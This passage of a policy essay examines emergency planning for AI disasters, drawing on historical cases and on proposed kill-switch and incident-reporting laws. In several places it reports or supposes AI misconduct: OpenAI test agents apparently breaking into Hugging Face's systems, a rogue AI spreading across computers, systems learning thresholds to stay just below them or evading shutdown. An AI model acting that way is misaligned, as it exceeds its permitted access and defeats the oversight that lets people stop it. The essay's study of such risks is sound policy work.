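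Software security offers another compromise. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire, without describing the flaw. A government could similarly announce that it had found a serious gap in its AI emergency plans and say when it intended to close the gap. This would put some pressure on officials while telling attackers little, unless the gap was in a system so small that naming the system would reveal the problem.

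Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on some of the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the report from its hash, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the text. A government could do the same with a secret contingency plan. After an emergency, it could release the plan and prove that officials had agreed to it beforehand. The hash would make it difficult for officials to rewrite the plan afterwards to match what they had done, though it would not show that the plan was good.

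The hardest details to decide whether to publish are the thresholds at which a plan takes effect. Developers have to know them to report incidents, and a foreign government may be calmer if it knows them too. But an attacker who knows the exact figures can try to stay just below them, and so could an AI system that had learned them from its training data. A government could publish the kinds of event that count, such as an AI agent operating on outside computers without permission, and give the precise figures only to developers and the officials who receive their reports. That would have been enough for OpenAI's staff on call in June, who needed to know when to stop a test but didn't need the figures to be public.

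## Whether plans made in advance work when disaster comes

A plan is worth keeping from attackers only if it would help in a disaster. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that many plans wouldn't. He studied preparations for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up very large oil spills. Planners had little or no experience of these disasters, so they often argued that they were like familiar ones. Civil defence officials, for example, likened nuclear war to natural disasters.

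Clarke called the resulting plans "fantasy documents". In Clarke's view they had no chance of success, but they persuaded the public and the organisations that wrote them that somebody was in control. The planners weren't necessarily lying, since people can believe their own plans. This is false assurance, meaning confidence based on having a plan rather than on evidence that the plan works.

### The oil spill in Prince William Sound

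On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off southern Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Six contingency plans were in force. The most important belonged to Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989) describes it as 248 pages long, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted that the plan include a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, which Alyeska called "highly unlikely" and covered in two pages.

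The table compares that scenario with the real spill. The facts come from Clarke and from the National Response Team's *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a report to the president by 14 federal agencies.

| | Alyeska's scenario | The real spill |
|---|---|---|
| First equipment arrives | Within 5 hours | After more than 10 hours |
| Weather | Calm seas, light wind | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
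| Coordination | Every agency knows its role | No workable chain of command |

The barge that should have carried the booms (floating barriers) was empty when the call came, and reloading it took hours. Alaska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but an effective response needed nearly 500,000. Alyeska had expected crews to recover half the oil at sea and only 5 per cent to remain in the environment. Government scientists later estimated that crews had recovered about 14 per cent in all.

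A faster response might not have changed much, because Alyeska had promised to do something nobody knew how to do. Clarke doubted that any amount of boom could have contained so large a slick, and the National Response Team agreed that the spill was beyond the equipment then in use in the United States.

The National Response Team also wrote that the plans had "an unreal quality" and had arguably encouraged a dangerous complacency. In the early 1980s Alyeska had given its full-time spill team other duties, and the Coast Guard had reduced its ability to track ships near Valdez. When a Coast Guard admiral heard about the accident, he said, "That's impossible. We have the perfect system." But the port had also gone 12 years without a catastrophe, which could explain the complacency just as well.

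According to a statement in the Alaska Legislature's files defending the officials who approved Alyeska's plan, everyone who reviewed the plan learned that a spill of only 4,000 barrels (168,000 gallons) would put oil on the shore even in ideal conditions. If so, the reviewers knew this and approved the plan anyway. Honest warnings in a plan evidently don't prevent false assurance if nobody has to act on them.

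The people who did best had no official role. Fishermen from Cordova and other villages asked first Exxon and then the state to protect Sawmill Bay, which had an important salmon hatchery. When nothing happened, they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay. Clarke concluded that the official bodies had been paralysed by too much organisation. But Alyeska's planners, who had already identified Sawmill Bay as a priority, had failed to work out how many people and how much equipment it would take to protect it.

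Later planners learned from the Exxon Valdez spill. A 1990 federal law made oil companies plan for a worst-case spill, and Alyeska, the company that runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, now pays local fishing crews to train for one.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much broader test than one oil spill, which can't show how often plans fail. In October 2019, shortly before the pandemic, three organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. The United States later recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths, while New Zealand had very few in the first two years.

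Early studies suggested that this was more than bad luck. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' preparedness scores and how quickly they detected the virus or how many people died. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) adjusted for differences such as age and still found no meaningful link between the scores and rates of infection or death. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

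Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different result by changing how they measured deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to COVID-19, but one has good laboratories and identifies 900 of those deaths while the other identifies 300. The better-prepared country appears to have done three times as badly. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. The researchers therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusted for age. On that measure, better-prepared countries had lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

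Several people who worked on the 2023 study had also worked on the index, so they had some interest in vindicating it. The *Lancet* study had also allowed for age and unreported cases, so more careful statistics alone don't explain why the results differ. Preparedness probably helped a little, but the index measured what a country could do, and the pandemic also tested whether its leaders would act and the public would cooperate.

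### The epidemic that never came

Governments can also act on a warning that turns out to be wrong. In February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. Within weeks President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme went well as an operation. Health workers immunised 45 million people in ten weeks, according to Sencer and Millar (2006) in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. But about 450 of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* cites a Centers for Disease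 Control estimate that vaccination added a risk of about one case per 100,000 people. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the reported deaths among these cases at 25. No epidemic followed, and the government halted the programme on 16 December.

The decision to prepare was still reasonable. Suppose the vaccinations would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic but were certain to kill 25 people. They would then save lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 400. In early 1976, many experts thought the chance was higher.

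Giving people the vaccine before the virus had appeared anywhere else is harder to defend. One member of the government's advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it. Sencer and Millar, who helped to run the programme, reply that flu might have spread faster than health workers could vaccinate. That was a serious worry, since even a very quick campaign reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks. But officials had not agreed when to reconsider if the virus did not appear elsewhere. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the next administration asked to review the affair, criticised them for treating production and vaccination as a single decision. Sencer and Millar also say that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has adopted it.

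They still conclude that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Sencer lost his job as director of the CDC over the programme, so he was not a neutral judge. The programme also damaged public trust in flu vaccines for years, a harm they largely leave out of their argument.

The CDC's system for detecting side effects, which was part of the 1976 plan, deserves more credit than it usually gets because it found the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A plan for AI emergencies could similarly assign someone to measure the harm that the response is doing.

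### Repairs for the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would behave as if it were 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on the problem, known as Y2K, range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004) he points out that countries that did little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In September 1999 a US Senate panel warned of possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, but these did not happen. Quiggin argues that most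 organisations should have waited to see what broke and then fixed it, with advance repairs only for the few systems that could not be allowed to fail.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35 per cent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, as companies began using dates in 2000. No critical system failed that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was that none would. This is a good argument for looking at early results, but weak evidence of how unrepaired systems would have behaved, because many companies had finished their most important repairs by then.

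Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, defends the repairs in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Engineers found many faults by setting clocks forward. When a Swedish utility did this at a nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Thomas also cites figures suggesting that Italy did more than it appeared to. It spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Late starters could also use tools that others had paid to develop, which cut the price of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents.

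The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also judged, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the $100 billion spent in the United States was justified. It suggested that countries had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, and that some had set their clocks back. Countries also had little reason to admit problems. Official reports from 32 countries listed no incidents, though reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News.

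Thomas had sold Y2K services, the committee had urged people to spend the money, and Quiggin had written sceptical columns before the event, so none of them was neutral. Quiggin's comparison with Italy seems persuasive for ordinary office systems, where a wrong date on an invoice does little harm. The Senate committee's own evidence also shows that the danger was shrinking. By late 1999, tests had reduced the expected failure rate of chips built into equipment from 2 or 3 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

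But waiting for something to break is safe only if somebody notices when it does. At a hospital in Sheffield, a Y2K fault gave 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome, and staff took four months to discover it. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that four of the women gave birth to babies with the condition and two others had late abortions.

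### The preparedness paradox

When nothing happened on 1 January 2000, "everyone claimed victory", as Quiggin later wrote in *Y2K*. The people who had organised the repairs said the repairs had worked, and the sceptics said there had never been a problem. This is the preparedness paradox, in which a disaster that people have prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen, so it is hard to tell whether the preparation succeeded or was wasted.

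Probability shows how little a quiet outcome can teach. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threat is real, and that preparation would stop a real threat 90 per cent of the time. If nothing happens, the chance that the threat was real is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47 per cent

so the official has learned almost nothing. If preparation would have stopped the threat only 20 per cent of the time, the same quiet outcome would lower the chance to 17 per cent. The more faith people have in their preparations, the less a peaceful year should change their minds about the danger.

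Researchers need evidence other than the outcome to judge whether preparation worked. They can look at places that didn't prepare, as Quiggin did with Italy, test a system deliberately, as the Swedish utility did, or study near misses. Governments rarely pay for such work. Quiggin found no serious official evaluation of Australia's Y2K programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion.

He thinks the incentives favour too much preparation, because a sceptic who is wrong takes the blame while nobody suffers for spending too much. This fits Y2K, which everyone understood and which had a fixed date. Most disasters have neither feature, and for them the incentives seem to favour too little preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward politicians for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the researchers' estimate,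 each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Planning for AI disasters is probably closer to this case, because there is no fixed date on which people will learn who was right, and a politician who pays for a plan may never be able to show that it was needed.

### Do warnings cause panic?

Officials sometimes keep a danger quiet because they expect the public to panic. Sociologists have been looking for panic in disasters since the 1950s and have rarely found it. Enrico Quarantelli found that people flee in panic mainly when they believe they are about to be trapped. John Drury and colleagues (2009) collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings of July 2005, who mostly described strangers helping one another.

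Disbelief is a more common reaction to a warning than panic. People tend to check with neighbours, relatives or the news before they act, which delays their response. They may then do more than officials asked. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, perhaps 3,500 people in all. About 144,000 people left, mostly in an orderly way, but a plan that provided for only 3,500 would have been far too small.

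Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials' fear of panic can do more harm than panic itself, because it leads them to withhold information that people need. False alarms are a better reason for caution about issuing warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, presumably because people had stopped heeding them.

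Most of this research concerns physical dangers such as fires and storms. In a bank run, however, the last people to withdraw their money may get nothing, so everyone has good reason to hurry, much like the trapped crowd that Quarantelli described. A warning that an AI system might disrupt payments could therefore cause a rush that a warning about hospitals or power stations would not. Officials could prepare by deciding beforehand how they would guarantee deposits and supply cash.

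### What AI planners have learned so far

If an AI system spread across the world's computers, governments would have only drastic options. Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three in 2025: disabling electronic equipment over very wide areas, shutting down the internet, and using specialised AI systems against the rogue one. He doubted that any would work reliably. The first two would also do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, and that losing digital infrastructure could cause supplies to collapse. An AI system built to fight the rogue one might become dangerous itself.

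A government could easily turn these options into a fantasy document by listing them under a heading such as "final measures" and assuming that everyone cooperates. Vermeer's assessment instead shows how weak the options are, which gives readers more reason to spend money on detecting trouble early.

Nobody can practise shutting down the real internet, so planners rely on tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency. In RAND Europe's sessions, officials lost time because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. In another RAND exercise, called Robot Insurgency, participants playing senior American officials faced cyberattacks without knowing whether a person, a foreign state or an AI system was behind them, and the right response depended heavily on which it was. Such exercises are good at exposing confusion among people, but they can't show what a real AI system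 would do, because the organisers decide what the AI does in the exercise.

It is less certain whether exercises improve the response to a real disaster. Participants usually report feeling better prepared, but a fantasy document could make them feel the same way. An exercise helps only if somebody corrects the faults it reveals. Alyeska held drills before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but the National Response Team found that the company had not made adequate use of the criticisms it received after them. When police in Manchester rehearsed for a terrorist attack in 2016, the officer in charge of the first response was overwhelmed and failed to keep the other emergency services informed. Much the same thing happened a year later, when a bomber killed 22 people at a concert there, and the fire service took more than two hours to arrive.

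In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert 23 days before the company connected its own agents with the attack. It then responded within days. A plan that began when OpenAI made that connection could therefore have saved a few days at most, while one that required staff to stop the test at the first alert could have saved more than three weeks and prevented the break-in. OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not announced the intrusion first.

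In June, OpenAI's staff made a mistake that Clarke calls the disqualification heuristic, the habit of filtering out evidence that a system is unsafe and noticing evidence that it is safe. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), published five months before the attack, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that people often dismissed worrying behaviour in AI systems as "glitches". She and her co-authors expect loss of control to come gradually, and prefer steady monitoring to a rushed intervention in a crisis. They also suggest judging how serious an incident is by asking whether people could still reverse it. Staff on call can ask this without knowing what an AI system is trying to do.

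### Which details are still useful after a surprise

Even the memo that recommends runbooks says that most organisations will prepare for the wrong crisis. Britain did so before COVID-19, according to the official inquiry's first report (2024). The government's main strategy, written for influenza in 2011, concentrated on coping with a disease rather than stopping its spread. New Zealand had also planned for influenza, but its government abandoned that approach in March 2020 and set out to eliminate the virus. So planning for the wrong disaster needn't ruin the response if leaders are willing to drop the plan.

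South Korea had more success with a different kind of preparation. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed the law to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency before full approval. In January 2020, officials called in the companies that could make a COVID-19 test and promised them quick approval. The officials needed legal authority and had to know whom to call, but nobody needed to have predicted the virus.

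The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed New York's emergency operations centre, which was at the World Trade Center. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf (2003) describe how staff set up a replacement on a pier within days. The staff were partly lucky, because the city had already arranged to use the pier for an exercise on 12 September. But they also knew one another and understood what an operations centre had to do, so they could rebuild it without the original equipment or written instructions.

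Contacts can also carry over from one danger to another. The Senate committee found that Y2K had strengthened relationships between federal agencies and, for the first time, had put emergency managers in every state in direct contact with the national agency simultaneously. In 1976, the vaccination programme met several surprises, including children who didn't respond to a single dose and manufacturers who refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. The CDC coped with many of these problems because one unit could draw on anyone in the organisation. In Prince William Sound, by contrast, nobody wanted to take an important decision alone, which one official compared to a pilot losing an engine and radioing the airline's chief executive for instructions.

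A pilot who loses an engine follows a checklist. Scripted steps are valuable here because engines fail in a limited number of ways, and crews can practise each of them in a simulator. Some steps in an AI incident are nearly as predictable. Whatever an AI agent has done, its developer will probably need to cut off its access to other computers, preserve the records of what it did and tell the companies affected. Staff can write these steps down and rehearse them now. But anyone scripting the whole course of an attempted takeover would have to guess the AI system's goals and how people would react, and would probably get much of it wrong.

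Planners can also avoid writing a fantasy document by giving figures for what each promise requires. Alyeska named the bays it would protect but not the crews and hours this would take. If an AI plan calls for shutting down a data centre, it should state who there can give the order at night, how long the shutdown takes, which hospitals depend on the machines, and when somebody last tried shutting them down.

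## Who writes the emergency plans and what powers they create

Naming an official who can order a data centre to shut down at night is useful only if the law gives that official the power to do it. Legislatures often create such powers just after a disaster, so whoever has a draft law ready can influence what a government is allowed to do for years.

### The Patriot Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The act made it easier for American police and intelligence agencies to intercept communications, obtain business records and search homes without immediately telling the owners. The Justice Department was able to send Congress a draft about a week after the attacks partly because it had sought several of these powers in the 1990s without getting them.

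Having a bill ready wasn't enough to get it passed. The House Judiciary Committee wrote a more restrained bill and approved it 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it just before the vote with a text closer to what the administration wanted. Only one senator voted against the final Act.

Congress had set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, so it had to vote again to keep them. It made most of them permanent but renewed the power to obtain business records only for a limited time. The National Security Agency then secretly used that power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended this in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it. An expiry date is weak protection if legislators don't know how officials are using the power they are renewing.

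An author's preoccupations can also skew a plan. American officials once derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 disaster scenarios. Twelve of these concerned terrorism, which tilted the list towards that threat, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). For AI, the paper suggests that planners choose scenarios by a rule they announce beforehand. For example, they could pick three yes-or-no properties, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and include one scenario for each of the eight combinations.

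In a small trial of this method, two capabilities ranked near the top under most of the strategies a government might adopt: mobilising its own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on the ranking because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. But anyone who suspects bias in a plan made this way can at least see how the planners chose what to prepare for.

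### What the AI companies are rehearsing

Several groups already have proposals ready for the aftermath of an AI disaster. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision and notes that a bipartisan draft from two members of the House, the Great American AI Act, appeared alongside it. The campaign group ControlAI has written a complete British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence.

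In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen politically after a catastrophe. They expected a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios, which published the report, that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises covered a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

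According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and then move fast to shut AI down. They also expect Congress to struggle, because many of its members don't understand the technology, the economy depends on building AI infrastructure, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The companies know that regulation can't pass yet, but they want to influence the laws that politicians consider after the first disaster. They plan for this mainly by trying to educate members of Congress.

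Critics quickly objected to the companies' planning. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* quotes Ravi Mangla of the Working Families Party as saying that if companies are planning for a catastrophe, "we should be regulating them to prevent" it. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI. These objections are good reasons to want prevention as well as planning, but they don't show that the companies should stop planning.

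A company can plan to limit the harm from a disaster or to limit the regulation that follows it. Emergency brakes on AI systems are meant to limit harm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building them, though researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Arguments against a pause, prepared for use right after an attack, are meant to limit regulation. One way to tell the two kinds of plan apart is to ask who would suffer if the company lost the plan. Losing the instructions for cutting off a runaway agent would put the public in more danger, while losing the arguments against a pause would probably hurt mainly the company.

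Educating Congress is harder to classify. A senator who doesn't know that people can run an open-weight model on their own computers might vote for a shutdown law that couldn't work, so a briefing could improve the law. The memo on runbooks also recommends that AI policy organisations do this when a policy window opens, and it would be inconsistent to praise them for having proposals ready and condemn companies for the same thing. But a company stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the senator concludes. Curi's sources are mostly unnamed, so we can't tell from her report how much of the planning serves each purpose.

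Some of the companies' public proposals go beyond weak regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares three of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that could block a model's release immediately, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman favours an international forum that would certify companies and countries and reward compliance with access to frontier models and markets.

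All three would apply the rules only to the most powerful models. That suits companies that already employ the lawyers and security teams needed to comply, but those models also carry the greatest risk of catastrophe. Legislators can use parts of such drafts if someone with no stake in the outcome has read them closely before the emergency, as Khan did.

### Emergency powers without an emergency

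The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, worries more about governments than about companies. In an October 2026 article, it argues that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency happens. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this was significantly or moderately likely.

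Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, many of these laws let the governor suspend regulations, restrict people's movement and take over private property. A governor could therefore use these powers to respond to an AI scare.

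Cato says it proposes four reforms but numbers only three, the last of which covers both duration and scope:

- A governor should need objective, verifiable findings. These might come from a technical body independent of the company involved, and neither public anxiety nor a company's internal warning should be enough without outside scrutiny.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
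- Every declaration should have a fixed duration, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- Legislators should list the powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislators in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere set their own limits. Cato complains that these changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan than they needed to be.

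This shows that many Americans thought the old powers were too broad, but not that the limits would have improved the pandemic response or that fear of AI is already leading governors to declare emergencies. A federal action four months before the article appeared provides stronger support.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the order or explained its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could do similar things and that nobody had shown any harm.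 It trained a new safeguard, and access was fully restored on 1 July.

The United States had no law for shutting down an AI system, but the government used export controls to shut one down. Because there was no dedicated law, the shutdown came with no public standard of evidence, no agreed way to challenge it and no expiry date. Under Cato's 14-day rule, the order would have lapsed on 26 June unless legislators had approved it.

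Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an obvious interest in saying this because it has just had to withdraw its products, but its position is also close to Cato's.

### The case for settling shutdown authority now

A 2026 column in The Progressive argues that the government needs legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins, because weeks of congressional debate would take too long. The column, written by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers, calls for legislation "on the shelf" that Congress can pass when it is needed. But Congress would still have to vote on that bill during the crisis. A law already in force would let officials act immediately, including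 when they are mistaken.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, argued in a September 2025 report that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Whittaker adds in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the report, that existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an emergency shutdown power in 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, a minister could order the closure of a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. The minister would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the order in the High Court. Operators would install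 the necessary equipment in advance and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

The requirement to install equipment may matter as much as the legal power to order shutdowns. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases in which somebody could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. These findings depend on the two language models' judgment, but they suggest that a power to order shutdowns would, by itself, be least effective for AI agents, which are planners' main worry.

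A submission to the committee examining the British bill, published by the UK Parliament, likewise warns that the bill doesn't require anyone to prepare, before a crisis, a way of disabling an AI system or a fallback for the services that depend on it. Without a fallback, an operator might keep a compromised system running to avoid a blackout.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, or cut off customers' access, on request or in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks the bill is obviously sensible but notes that the maximum fine is around $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could pay the fine with a fifth of its revenue and carry on. A court order to stop would probably matter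 more.

Even a clear power and a working switch don't guarantee that anyone will use them. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and he later died. OpenAI's staff could also have stopped their test in June, but they didn't think they needed to.

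The British government rejected a shutdown power on 11 September, after Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed a similar amendment. The government said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argued in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that a domestic switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent AI built in the United States.

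This is right about superintelligence built abroad, but the amendment's supporters also had in mind a more ordinary case, in which somebody uses a British data centre to carry out a cyberattack. Shutting down the computers running the attack would help even if similar models were running in other countries. A more serious objection is that a shutdown could also cut off the data centre's other customers, which might include hospitals and banks. A power to stop one AI system would therefore be much safer to use than a power to close the whole building.

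### What the law requires now

Most current laws call for companies to report on AI systems but don't give officials a way to stop them. The American federal government relies largely on companies' agreement. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Perez found that neither Congress nor the president's June executive order had settled who may order a halt. Of the 40 laws and other instruments he examined in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained a binding requirement to stop.

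California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A column in The Progressive argues that 15 days is too slow and that no public body in California can act on what it learns.

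The July attack on Hugging Face shows that when a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than its length. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, more than a week before the agents reached the internet. But if the limit had started to run only when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, even 24 hours would have made no difference.

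The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. That gives it more power than American regulators have, though withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't switch it off elsewhere. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". As Perez points out, the Act doesn't say in enough detail who may press the button or when.

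British policy changed several times in the autumn of 2026. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers. She warned that reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an attack. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, such rules would have required a report from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were, but not from OpenAI.

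On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would set out the details. In November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and officials at the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, he promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. Narayan advised people to open a second bank account. The government responded to the attack and the letter within weeks, but with promises rather than a shutdown power.

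### Limits that both sides accept

Cato wants to restrain emergency powers and Sobel wants to create one, but their proposals have much in common. The table compares them with the American order of June, which neither of them designed.

| | Cato's limits | Sobel's amendment | The June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Verifiable findings that outsiders have examined | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | A way round the safeguards, with no specific finding disclosed |
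| Scope | Only powers that legislators have listed for AI incidents | Data centres and AI systems | Two models, for foreign users and in practice for everyone |
| End | A fixed date, unless legislators vote to renew | When the operator has reduced the risk and set up monitoring | After 19 days, once Anthropic had added a safeguard |
| Outside review | The legislature | The High Court | None known |

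People planning for other emergencies want similar limits. According to the University of Exeter, a report on Britain's new War Book, the government's plan for defending the country in a war, recommends that any new powers be "just, effective and reversible".

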